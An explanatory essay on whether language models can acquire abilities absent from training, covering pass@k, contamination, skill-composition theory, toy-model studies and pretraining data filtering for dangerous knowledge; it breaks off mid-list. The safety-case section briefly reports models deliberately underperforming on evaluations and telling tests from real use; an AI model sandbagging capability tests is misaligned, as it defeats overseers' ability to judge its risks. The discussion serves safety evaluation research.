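# Can language models do what they were not trained to do? Training data, transfer and unfamiliar tasks

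## The question, and what "not trained on it" and "cannot do it" can mean

Language models are computer programs that read and write text. They get their abilities from data, whereas older software relied on rules written by programmers. Developers train a model on a very large body of text, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal settings until it predicts the text well. The trained model can answer questions, translate, write software and, with access to other programs, operate a computer. Because these abilities come from data, people often infer what a model can do from what it was trained on. If nobody trained a model on a technique, such as a way round a particular security measure, it seems to follow that the model cannot carry it out.

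Written out, the inference runs as follows.

Absence premise: The technique was absent from the model's training.

Limit premise: A model can do only what its training contained.

Conclusion: The model cannot perform the technique.

The argument is valid as long as "absent", "contained" and "cannot" each keep one meaning throughout, but in ordinary use they rarely do. On a weak reading of the limit premise, a model owes everything it can do to its training, which hardly anyone would dispute. But the conclusion follows only on a much stronger reading, that every ability must have had its own examples in the data. Someone can accept the weak reading and reject the strong one, just as they can believe that a cook learned everything she knows in kitchens without believing that she can make only dishes she has watched someone else make.

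Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, come close to the strong reading when they write that "model capabilities directly distill their training corpora". The same paper also describes a case that counts against that reading. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was trained on English documents that contained only occasional scraps of French, but researchers could get it to produce basic French with a suitable prompt. Because the training data included some French, the case does not refute the limit premise. But someone who sorted the documents by language and found only English ones would have wrongly concluded that the model could not produce French.

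### How a model is trained

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, which can include removing duplicates and dangerous material. They then pretrain the model, which is the first and largest stage of training. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that followed in the text, then slightly changes the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make that token more probable.

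Post-training comes next. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task and the algorithm rewards the successful ones, such as mathematics solutions that a checker can verify. This complicates the absence premise, because the rewarded attempts are part of the training but are not in any collected document. A search of the pretraining text would therefore miss a technique that the model stumbled on during reinforcement learning.

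Finally, developers build a system around the model, which may include web access, other tools and scaffolding (software that lets the model plan and act over many steps). Whatever the model reads at this stage enters its prompt but does not change its weights. Researchers call the use of such material in-context learning.

### Four kinds of absence and three kinds of test

"Not trained on it" can mean at least four things. Take an exercise from a public set of programming problems: write a Python function that flattens a nested list, turning lists within lists into one plain list. A model's training may have lacked the exact item, meaning this problem and its solution, but included thousands of similar problems. It may have lacked the whole subject, with no Python code at all. It may have included plenty of Python but no targeted training, meaning no practice at writing functions on request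 and no rewards for doing so. Or the model may lack the component skills that could be combined to solve the problem, such as handling lists and repeating a step until nothing is left to do.

GPT-3 lacked targeted training in this sense. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence both that it could program and that it could not. The paper reports that GPT-3 could write simple programs from short descriptions, although nobody had explicitly trained it to generate code, but that it solved none of the 164 programming problems the researchers wrote by hand as a test.

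*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) further distinguishes between text that is missing altogether and text that the model reads but never has to predict. In its experiments, models learned a skill later when the data for it was withheld, but progress on the remaining data partly made up for the loss.

What "cannot do it" means depends on the test. The narrowest test is an unaided first attempt. A broader one allows many attempts, with documents, tools and feedback on errors, which is closer to how a determined person would use the system. The broadest also allows a little further training, which anyone with access to the weights can do. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's best performance "elicitation". A capability is therefore what a model can do under stated conditions, and the claim "the model cannot do X"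 is incomplete without those conditions.

We can therefore classify any study of the subject by what was missing from the model's training and how the researchers tested the model. Each cell in the table below gives the question that a study of that kind can answer.

| Missing from training | Unaided first attempt | Many attempts, with documents, tools and feedback | After a little further training |
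|---|---|---|---|
| Exact item | Can the model solve a new problem of a familiar kind? | Does persistence get it past small differences? | How far do a few similar problems help? |
| Whole subject | Did it pick up the subject from other material? | Can it learn the subject from a manual? | How much data brings the subject back? |
| Targeted training | Did general training produce the ability anyway? | Can it work out the task by trial and error? | How quickly does practice take effect? |
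| Component skills | Is there anything to combine? | Can outside material supply the missing pieces? | Must the training build the skills from nothing? |

How much a failure or a success shows depends on the column. A model that fails on its first unaided attempt might still succeed with a manual and an afternoon of retries. Failure after serious elicitation and further training is much better evidence that the model cannot do the task. Success is stronger evidence of ability when the model has had less help. A first-attempt success in a subject missing from the data would be remarkable, while a success after further training may only show that the further training taught the task. The row matters as much. When a model without the component skills fails, that is little evidence about whether a model that has those skills, but has never seen them put together, could combine them.

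### Counting attempts

Researchers measure the effect of repeated attempts with a quantity called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Running k attempts once and noting the outcome gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n of attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only wrong answers, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one right answer. For a whole test, they average the result over the problems.

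Suppose that a model gives 2 correct answers in 100 samples. At k = 1 the fraction is 98/100, so pass@1 is 2%. At k = 50 the fraction reduces to (50 × 49)/(100 × 99), or about 0.25, so the same model's pass@50 is about 75%. Putting the observed 2% into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives only 64% here, and this method underestimates pass@k on average. Real models show similar gaps. Codex, a GPT model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on public code, solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each.

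A short run of failures is also weak evidence that a model cannot do a task if the user can keep trying. A model that succeeds on 3% of attempts will fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time, but it will succeed at least once in 50 attempts nearly 80% of the time.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which helps a user only if they can recognise the right one. Running tests can identify a working program, but there is no such check for an essay or a medical opinion. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the formula assumes independent attempts and a reasonably large n relative to k. A system that reads an error message and adjusts its next attempt breaks the independence assumption, so its real success rate may be higher or lower than pass@k suggests.

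### Why absence is hard to verify

The first obstacle to checking what a model was trained on is the amount of text. According to *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent model, pretraining covered about 12.5 trillion tokens. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need something like 70,000 years to read that much. Developers also seldom release the text, so most outsiders cannot check it at all. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large developers on what they disclose, found that training data was among the areas where they were most opaque. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the later edition also added indicators and companies.

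Even with full access to the training data, we would have to decide what counts as a match. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. It still completed about 40% of them. With a stricter filter, which also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. The passages that could still be completed included some with near-duplicates or shorter overlapping fragments left in the data, and some that followed a predictable pattern such as counting. I would not read this as proof of abilities that don't depend on the training data, because the text that was absent under one definition of a match was mostly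 present under another.

Training data can also contain a test problem in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are training items that match a test problem in substance but not in wording. It found at least one for every problem in a set of basic Python exercises and for about 76% of a set of competition problems. No single standard cleaning method removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The search covered all of the post-training data but only a 1% sample of the pretraining data, and a sample of that size would miss a technique described in ten documents about 90% of the time. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents a search tool for very large collections of text, gives an example of the same exercise with different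 numbers, in which Alice has 8 pens in the training text and 5 in the test.

When training data are not public, researchers have to infer from the model's behaviour whether the data included test questions or answers, a problem known as contamination. *TRACER* (2026) notes that such methods often struggle to tell contamination from generalisation, and proposes classifying leakage by degree rather than as present or absent.

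Memorisation and generalisation also overlap inside the model. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) separates the information a model keeps about a particular dataset from what it learns about the process that produced the data. Models in that study memorised up to a certain capacity and then began to learn reusable patterns. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that the internal circuits behind generalisation appeared to be subsets of those behind memorisation. Spiesberger and colleagues describe an intermediate case, which they call shallow generalisation. Training on duplicates of some items in a test raised scores on its other items by up to 22 percentage points, but mostly did not improve scores on related tests. A technique can therefore be more or less present in training, so the premise that it was absent can be checked only against a stated threshold.

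### Inability arguments in safety cases

The inference matters most when someone must decide whether to release a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents a safety case covering cyberattacks. It makes an inability argument, which holds that the system could not do the harmful thing even without any safeguards. A control argument relies on the safeguards, and a trustworthiness argument holds that the system would behave well even if it could do harm.

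The template starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk. Developers identify the easiest ways the model could lead to harm, for example by raising a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. They then choose proxy tasks, which should track the real ability, and set a threshold for each. The claim holds if the model scores below every threshold.

An inability argument of this kind needs representative tasks and thorough elicitation. It doesn't need the absence premise or the limit premise, because training data play no part in that chain. The most demanding standard that Goemans and colleagues describe requires evaluators to refine prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning until more effort brings little gain. They concede that even then, a state attacker may have better training examples than the evaluators.

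A model might also underperform on purpose. Work from 2024 treated this as hypothetical and very unlikely for the models of that time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that models have since distinguished tests from real use more often. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists this among the open objections to one inability argument, and judges that many of the objections would defeat such an argument if it stood alone.

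An argument based on what developers left out of training could support a stronger claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". No set of tests covers every modification, but if the model never acquired the ability, a clever prompt cannot elicit it and the model cannot hide it from evaluators. Rathi and Radford make a similar practical case for filtering training data, arguing that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

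This version, however, needs both premises. The filter has to catch the relevant material in all its paraphrases, and the remaining data must not supply the ability by another route. Tools leave a further gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, points out that a model trained without a capability may still acquire it through online retrieval. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering, hypothesizes that filtering can keep out precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity. A way around a security measure could depend on one obscure fact, which a filter might remove, or on a new combination of ordinary skills, which no developer would want to remove.

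New techniques are the hardest case for both kinds of argument. Goemans and colleagues separate novel cyberattacks from conventional ones because evaluators may be unable to foresee a novel attack, or to test for it. For novel attacks they rely instead on monitoring after release, and they warn that harm could arrive faster than the response. If nobody has devised a technique yet, the absence premise holds at least for the documents developers collected, since none of them could describe it. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on whether the strong reading of the limit premise is true.

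## What learning theory predicts, and small models built to check it

Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a program can learn from examples. Its best-known results include the no-free-lunch theorems. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), these state that no single algorithm can solve all problems well without strong assumptions about those problems. At first, this looks like a proof of the strong reading of the limit premise.

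For example, suppose a program must learn a rule that labels every string of three binary digits "yes" or "no", and it sees the labels of six of the eight strings. If every possible rule is equally likely, the two missing labels are equally likely to be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no, whatever the other six were. Any method of guessing will get one of the two right on average, so the six examples don't help the program predict the labels it hasn't seen.

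The weak point is the assumption that every rule is equally likely, because almost all possible rules have no pattern. We can measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand can be compressed by more than 10 bits, because there are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that short. Ordinary text can be compressed by far more. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that real learning problems share a lot of structure, that neural networks are well suited to it, and that a general preference for simple answers is enough for learning on simple data.

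If the theorem ruled out techniques a model was not trained on, it would also rule out sorting emails a spam filter has never seen, yet spam filters do this routinely. It is more useful to ask how much structure a new task shares with the tasks the model was trained on.

### A ceiling on errors in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied this question for programs that sort inputs into two classes. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the mail of existing users (the source domain) and then given to a new user (the target domain). Apart from a term for the error of estimating from limited samples, their bound for a trained filter h is

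ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_T(h) is the filter's error rate on the new user's mail, and ε_S(h) is its error rate on mail like the mail it was trained on.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the two domains are for this kind of filter. Any two filters that the learning method could produce will disagree on some fraction of source mail and some fraction of target mail. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of filters, is ½ d(S, T). Source and target mail can differ in many ways that leave this gap small. Researchers can estimate such a divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The worse the classifier does, the closer the domains are.

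The last term, λ, is the error rate of h* on source mail plus its error rate on target mail, where h* is the single filter that makes this sum smallest. λ is large when the two domains conflict, for instance when existing users read newsletters and the new user treats them as spam.

The proof takes three steps. First, h can be wrong on target mail only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Second, they disagree on target mail at most ½ d(S, T) more often than on source mail. Third, they disagree on source mail only where one of them is wrong. The error of h on target mail is therefore at most its error on source mail, plus ½ d(S, T), plus the errors of h* on source and target mail, which add up to λ.

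Suppose the source error is 2%, half the divergence is 40% and λ is 5%. The filter's error on the new user's mail could then be at most 47%, but it might be zero. If half the divergence were 95%, the ceiling would exceed 100% and rule nothing out. This is an upper bound, so it can't prove that a model is unable to do a task. That would take a lower bound, which sets a minimum for the error.

By definition, no available filter has a combined source and target error below λ. This puts a lower bound on target error, since a filter with a source error of 2% must have a target error of at least λ minus 2%. But to know that λ is large, we would already have to know that no setting of the weights does both tasks well, which is close to the point in dispute. For a language model, λ may well be small, because the prompt can indicate which task the user wants, in which case the correct answers for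 the two tasks need not conflict.

### More combinations than a corpus can show

The main theoretical argument against the strong reading is about how skills combine. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) assumes that language draws on a large set of basic skills and that understanding any piece of text requires a few of them, drawn at random. In a well-known example that the paper borrows, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A reader must resolve the pronoun "they", understand "because", and know that demonstrations can turn violent and that councils dislike this. Competence at a skill is the share of simple questions a model answers correctly about texts that require the skill, and competence at a set of four skills is the same share for texts that require all four.

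The theory takes as given the scaling laws, which are measured regularities in how prediction error falls as models and datasets grow, and does not analyse training itself. In the theory, texts mix skills at random, so a model that makes few errors can do badly on only a small share of skills or combinations of skills. Competence at combinations therefore improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. If a tenfold increase in scale halves the avoidable part of the prediction error, the larger model is guaranteed to do at least as well on pairs of skills as the smaller one was guaranteed to do on single skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four.

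The number of combinations is what makes this relevant to untrained abilities. From 1,000 skills we can choose four in

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997) / 24 ≈ 41 billion

ways. A pretraining run of 12.5 trillion tokens, the figure reported for Motif 3, would have about 300 tokens for each if someone rationed the text evenly. Real text is nothing like that even, since common combinations recur constantly and most others rarely or never appear.

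This argument is somewhat weaker if there are only 1,000 skills, because a single passage can show many combinations at once. But Arora and Goyal have tens of thousands of skills in mind, and 10,000 skills give about 416 trillion sets of four. Even if every 300-token passage used eight skills, and so displayed 70 sets of four, the same corpus would cover less than 1% of them. A model competent at 10% of the sets must then have learned most of those without direct examples.

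*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests the idea by repeatedly picking k skills at random from a list and asking a model to write a text that combines them. GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, did reasonably well with five skills at a time. Yu and colleagues argue from a simple probability calculation that it was probably combining skills in ways it had not seen in training.

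This evidence counts against the idea that every ability needs its own training examples, but it has limits. Arora and Goyal measure competence on texts from the training distribution, and they note that their measure does not cover changes in that distribution. Skill-Mix also names the skills to combine, whereas someone looking for a way round a security measure has to discover which skills are needed and in what order.

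### From D tasks to D^T tasks

In a later paper, *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study composition using tasks made of T steps, each of which uses one of D possible operations. There are D^T such tasks. They prove that a learner can handle nearly all of them after training on about D ln(100DT) tasks chosen at random. With 10 operations and 5 steps, that is about 86 training tasks out of 100,000.

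The number comes from requiring every operation to appear at least once at every step. The chance that a given operation never appears at a given step in n random tasks is (1 − 1/D)^n, which is at most e^(−n/D). When n is D ln(100DT), this bound is 1/(100DT). There are DT pairs of operation and step, so the chance that at least one is missing is at most 1%.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

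- The training tasks are a uniform random sample of the whole family.
- The number of examples of each training task grows without limit.
- Different operations produce measurably different outputs.
- The new task comes with enough solved examples for the learner to identify its operations.

The theory also shows only that some learner can do this, not that a transformer can. Abedsoltan and colleagues therefore tested transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on parity problems. Each task has a secret set of positions in a string of 0s and 1s, and the answer is whether the number of 1s at those positions is odd. The model sees solved examples in its prompt and must answer for a new string.

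When the model had to answer directly, it did barely better than chance on tasks withheld from training, no matter how many other tasks it had trained on. It did far better with chain of thought, where it wrote out intermediate steps, in this case the running answer after each secret position. Trained this way on about 122 tasks, with strings of 15 digits and seven secret positions, it was over 95% accurate on some 6,400 unseen tasks. The steps matter because without them each secret set is a single operation, with no parts to recombine for a new task.

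Another experiment, with strings of 10 digits and three secret positions, compared the effects of removing a combination and removing a component from the training data. When the researchers removed every training task whose secret set included both positions 4 and 6, the model still scored 96.2% on those tasks. When they instead removed every task with position 5 as the second secret position, it scored 45.6%, which is chance level. Position 5 had appeared elsewhere in the order during training, and a person would probably have applied what they learned there. Someone listing the skills covered by the training data would probably have included position 5, so it is risky to rely on intuition to decide which components a model has.

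### Errors over many steps

Abedsoltan and colleagues also trained models to translate a word through a chain of languages. The number of training tasks the models needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, which is faster than the theorem predicts. The researchers suggest that small mistakes may build up along the chain.

The main theoretical argument on the other side is that errors compound over many steps. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and any mistake makes the whole procedure fail, a 100-step procedure succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. At 0.9 per step, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. Abedsoltan and colleagues cite *Faith and Fate* (2023), on the limits of transformers in compositional tasks, among several studies that found it generally hard for language models to combine many steps.

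The arithmetic concerns the length of a procedure, though, so it applies to a long familiar one as much as to a new one. It supports the limit premise only if steps become less reliable when the combination is unfamiliar. It also holds only if nobody notices a mistake until the end.

Suppose instead that a reliable check follows each step and the model can retry. If each attempt at a step has a 0.9 chance of success, each step takes 1.11 attempts on average, so 100 steps take about 111 attempts, compared with 38,000 complete runs when the only check comes at the end. If the check catches only nine errors in ten but never rejects a correct step, the procedure that succeeded 37% of the time succeeds about 90% of the time.

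Like pass@k, these figures assume independent attempts, but a model that misunderstands a step may repeat the same mistake every time. Some steps, such as sending an email, also cannot be undone.

### How many tasks a small model must see

Several groups have studied what trained networks do in practice by training small models from scratch on artificial tasks, so that they know exactly what the training data contained.

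Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. The model sees up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and an output equal to their weighted sum plus noise, and must predict the output for new inputs. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in training while keeping the total number of examples fixed, then tested the model on new lists of weights.

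The study compared the model with two statistical methods. The first considers only the tasks in the training set and averages them according to how well each fits the examples in the prompt. The second, ridge regression, fits weights directly to the examples, so it also works on tasks outside the training set. With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved like the first method and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks rose, its behaviour became more like ridge regression.

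There was a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768). More training on the same tasks made the model more specialised below the threshold but more general above it, even though specialising would have given a lower training error. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model only retrieves what it has seen. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, whereas the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number.

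Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, also trained transformers on linear functions but tested them on tasks from outside the training distribution. As the training tasks became more diverse, the models moved from a solution that worked only within that distribution to one that worked across the entire task space. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a similar shift from memorising to generalising in several other settings.

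In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) found that training on diverse functions did not enable models to predict combinations of them reliably. They trained a model with 9.5 million parameters (adjustable weights) on examples from different families of functions, such as straight lines and sine waves. When its prompt contained examples from one of these families, the model predicted nearly as well as a model trained on that family alone. But when the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a sine wave, and both contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic.

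The model also failed on waves of extreme frequency. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of the billion training examples had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled fairly rare frequencies but began to fail as they moved outside the range that training had effectively covered.

The failure on sums may not contradict the parity results, because the training differed. Every parity task combined several operations, so the model had practice at combining them. In the study by Yadlowsky and colleagues, each training sequence came from a single function family, and no example showed a line and a wave added together, so addition itself may have been a missing component. Their result on extreme waves is harder to explain this way, since those waves needed no new operation, only a larger or smaller value of a familiar quantity.

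Neither 2023 study gives a threshold we can apply to language models. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks and count them. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to train a version of their model that read tokens, as a language model does, but its error did not fall much.

### Is chain-of-thought reasoning a mirage?

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for the limit premise in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They argue that written reasoning works on problems close to the training data but is a "brittle mirage" on problems further from it. Their test uses short strings of letters and two operations. One moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model applies two operations in a row and writes out the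 intermediate string.

The models got the full chain right 100% of the time on pairs of operations seen in training, 0.01% of the time on a new pair of familiar operations, and 0% of the time when an operation was itself new. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four.

The detailed results vary more than those headline figures. When training included every pair except the letter rotation applied twice, the models wrote the intermediate string correctly every time but then got the final answer wrong. When the test reversed the order of the two operations used in training, the final answer was right 100% of the time, but the score for the full chain was zero because the models wrote the intermediate step for the training order. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues replaced the alphabet shift with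 an operation that reverses the string, and success on new pairs of familiar operations rose to between 7% and 9% in two of the tests. This is still poor, but it suggests the near-zero result depends partly on the choice of operations.

The small number of training tasks may explain much of the failure. The models were trained on at most three pairs of operations, whereas the parity models were trained on over a hundred tasks and the regression models needed thousands. Three pairs can cover both operations in both positions, which would be enough for an ideal learner, but training a real network on so few pairs does little to favour a general rule over three memorised procedures.

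The gap was also easy to close. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on data in which previously unseen pairs made up only about 0.015%, performance on those pairs rose quickly. The initial failure is therefore a safety margin only if nobody supplies those few examples.

Zhao and colleagues support their account with an upper bound much like that of Ben-David and colleagues, and with the same weakness. The bound measures the difference between training and test data by total variation distance, which reaches its maximum whenever the two have no items in common. Testing only on a single withheld sum, such as 12 + 35, therefore gives the same distance as testing in a language the model has never seen. At that distance the bound exceeds the largest possible error. They also prove that success falls exponentially as tasks become more novel, but the proof assumes that each new element multiplies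 the chance of success by a factor below one.

The most common objection to these studies is that small models may not behave like large ones. Zhao and colleagues found similar behaviour in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, but they trained all of them only on letter puzzles, so the largest had more capacity than the smallest but no broader training. Size alone may not help with generalisation. Raventós and colleagues found that when they enlarged their smallest model, it needed more training tasks before it generalised.

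Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two general language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the puzzles and saw similar trends. This is better evidence because those models had been pretrained on a wide range of text. But the experiment still tests what a model learns from narrow training with arbitrary labels for the operations. A user, by contrast, can explain in English what each operation does, and the model can draw on what it learned in pretraining. Zhao and colleagues accept that their puzzles may not capture the variety of natural language, and that in realistic settings the brittleness may be subtler and depend more on the task.

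## Leaving a subject or a period out of pretraining

Letter puzzles let researchers control everything a model has seen, but they are very unlike ordinary language. Other researchers keep much of that control while using real text. They train one language model from scratch on a large collection of documents and another on the same collection with a subject left out, then compare the two.

Models like these, which differ only in their training data, are training twins. Comparing them can show that the data caused a difference in performance, which ordinary comparisons can't. If one company's model answers medical questions better than another's, the reason might be the medical text in its training data, but it could equally be the model's size, the length of its training or the quality of its post-training. Twins are the same in all respects except the data. If their scores differ by more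 than those of two training runs on the same data would, the difference in data must be the cause.

Removing documents leaves less text to train on, though, and a twin that trained for less time would probably be worse at everything. *Deep Ignorance* therefore repeated a little of the remaining text, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool. Both papers therefore compare a model that trained on documents about a subject with one that trained for the same time on other text instead. Each result holds only for models of that size trained on that remaining text. It can show that this model needed the missing documents, but a larger one might have learned some of the same things from what was left.

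### Removing whole documents

*Deep Ignorance* trained otherwise identical models with 6.9 billion parameters, with and without filtering meant to remove facts related to biological threats from the pretraining data. It used two filters, both based mainly on a blocklist of terms from papers on the subject. The stronger filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The weaker one used the same rule for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, a small model trained to recognise the subject, which returned about half of them to the training data.

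The test was a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to the dangerous ones. Someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46%, and the researchers had trained the unfiltered model only until it scored about 50%, so they made two harder versions. One dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other presented each answer separately, without the list of options, and checked which one the model gave the highest probability. On this second version the filtered models scored at about chance level, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

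Filtering lowered scores less on the version of the test that showed the answer options, possibly because the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Another result in the same study fits this explanation. The researchers further trained filtered models on documents about the subject that another model had rewritten to be false. They expected this to make the models even more ignorant, but it often raised their scores. False text can't teach correct facts, so the models had probably picked up enough of the vocabulary to exploit clues in the questions. A score somewhat above chance is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the subject.

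Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on information about weapons of mass destruction. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a cut of a third. The raw fall is only 2.9 percentage points, but a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing among four options. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above that level and the filtered one 5.8 points above it, so

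1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

A model that knows some of the answers and guesses the rest at random would score 33.7% if it knew about 11.6% of them, and 30.8% if it knew about 7.7%. Each score has an error of 0.4 points either way. If both scores were off by that much, the relative drop in the share of known answers could be as small as 25% or as large as about 41%.

This is a much weaker effect than near-chance performance, but the two tests differ. Chen and colleagues chose a filtering threshold that caused no significant loss on harmless tests, including related science, whereas *Deep Ignorance* deliberately removed too much. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model also had little of this knowledge to begin with, so filtering could not remove much.

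They also found that a classifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it filters. The classifier that best sorted specially written test documents needed too much compute to run on the whole collection, so they used it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. A model trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because real documents differ from the artificial ones used in testing.

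### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards each document as a whole. Rathi and Radford compared this with a filter that works on single tokens. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. According to their classifier, about 77% of the documents in their collection contained at least one medical token. Their document filter flagged 18% of the documents, and only about half the tokens in those were medical. It therefore discarded a lot of non-medical text and still left many medical passages in the collection.

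The token filter came in two versions. In the first, the model could see the medical words but was never trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaced the medical words, so the model never saw them.

For the largest models, the second version produced what the paper calls a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. Compute here is the amount of calculation that goes into training. To get the figure, the researchers measured how well the filtered model predicted medical text. They then worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. If C_f is the compute spent on the filtered model and C_b is the compute an unfiltered model needs to match it,

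slowdown = C_f / C_b

On medical text, the filtered model was no better than an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The study followed the common rule of training larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grows with the square of a model's size. By that rule, the filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute.

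The slowdown grew as the models got larger because the filtered models' predictions of medical text improved more slowly with scale than those of the unfiltered models. They did still improve, so the growing slowdown is not good evidence that scale can't make up for missing data. The filtered models were learning something about medical text from what remained, either from related subjects or from passages that the filter had missed.

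Text prediction is also a slightly unfair measure, because one version of the filter removes practice at predicting the filtered text. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on exam questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical sets and showed no noticeable loss on subjects outside medicine, except for a slight drop in biology with the token filters.

Their written answers to common health questions were also much worse. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, a model trained on filtered documents wrote that a cold typically occurs when the temperature is below 40°F. When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, a model trained without the medical words recommended regular lung cleaning. Both models gave fluent answers based on what they had learned about the ordinary words in the question. Better reasoning would not have helped them much, because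 the right answers depend on facts that someone had to observe.

### What gets past the filter

Every filter misses something, and a model might learn a subject from the little that remains. Rathi and Radford found that small increases in labelling errors made filtering much less effective, although a stricter threshold could compensate, with some loss of other abilities. They also found that leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made the slowdown about ten times smaller.

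*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could find 98% of the relevant documents only by flagging more irrelevant documents than relevant ones.

Shilov and colleagues try a different approach, in which the model reads the unwanted subject but stores it in a part that the developers can later delete. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developers set aside a small part of the network. In one model this was one of the 32 attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) and 64 of the 2,048 other units in each layer.
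2. When the model reads text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject, only the weights in the set-aside part change.
3. When it reads text labelled as safe, the set-aside part is off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
4. When the label is uncertain, the whole network is on and any weight can change.
5. After training, the developers set all the set-aside weights to zero.

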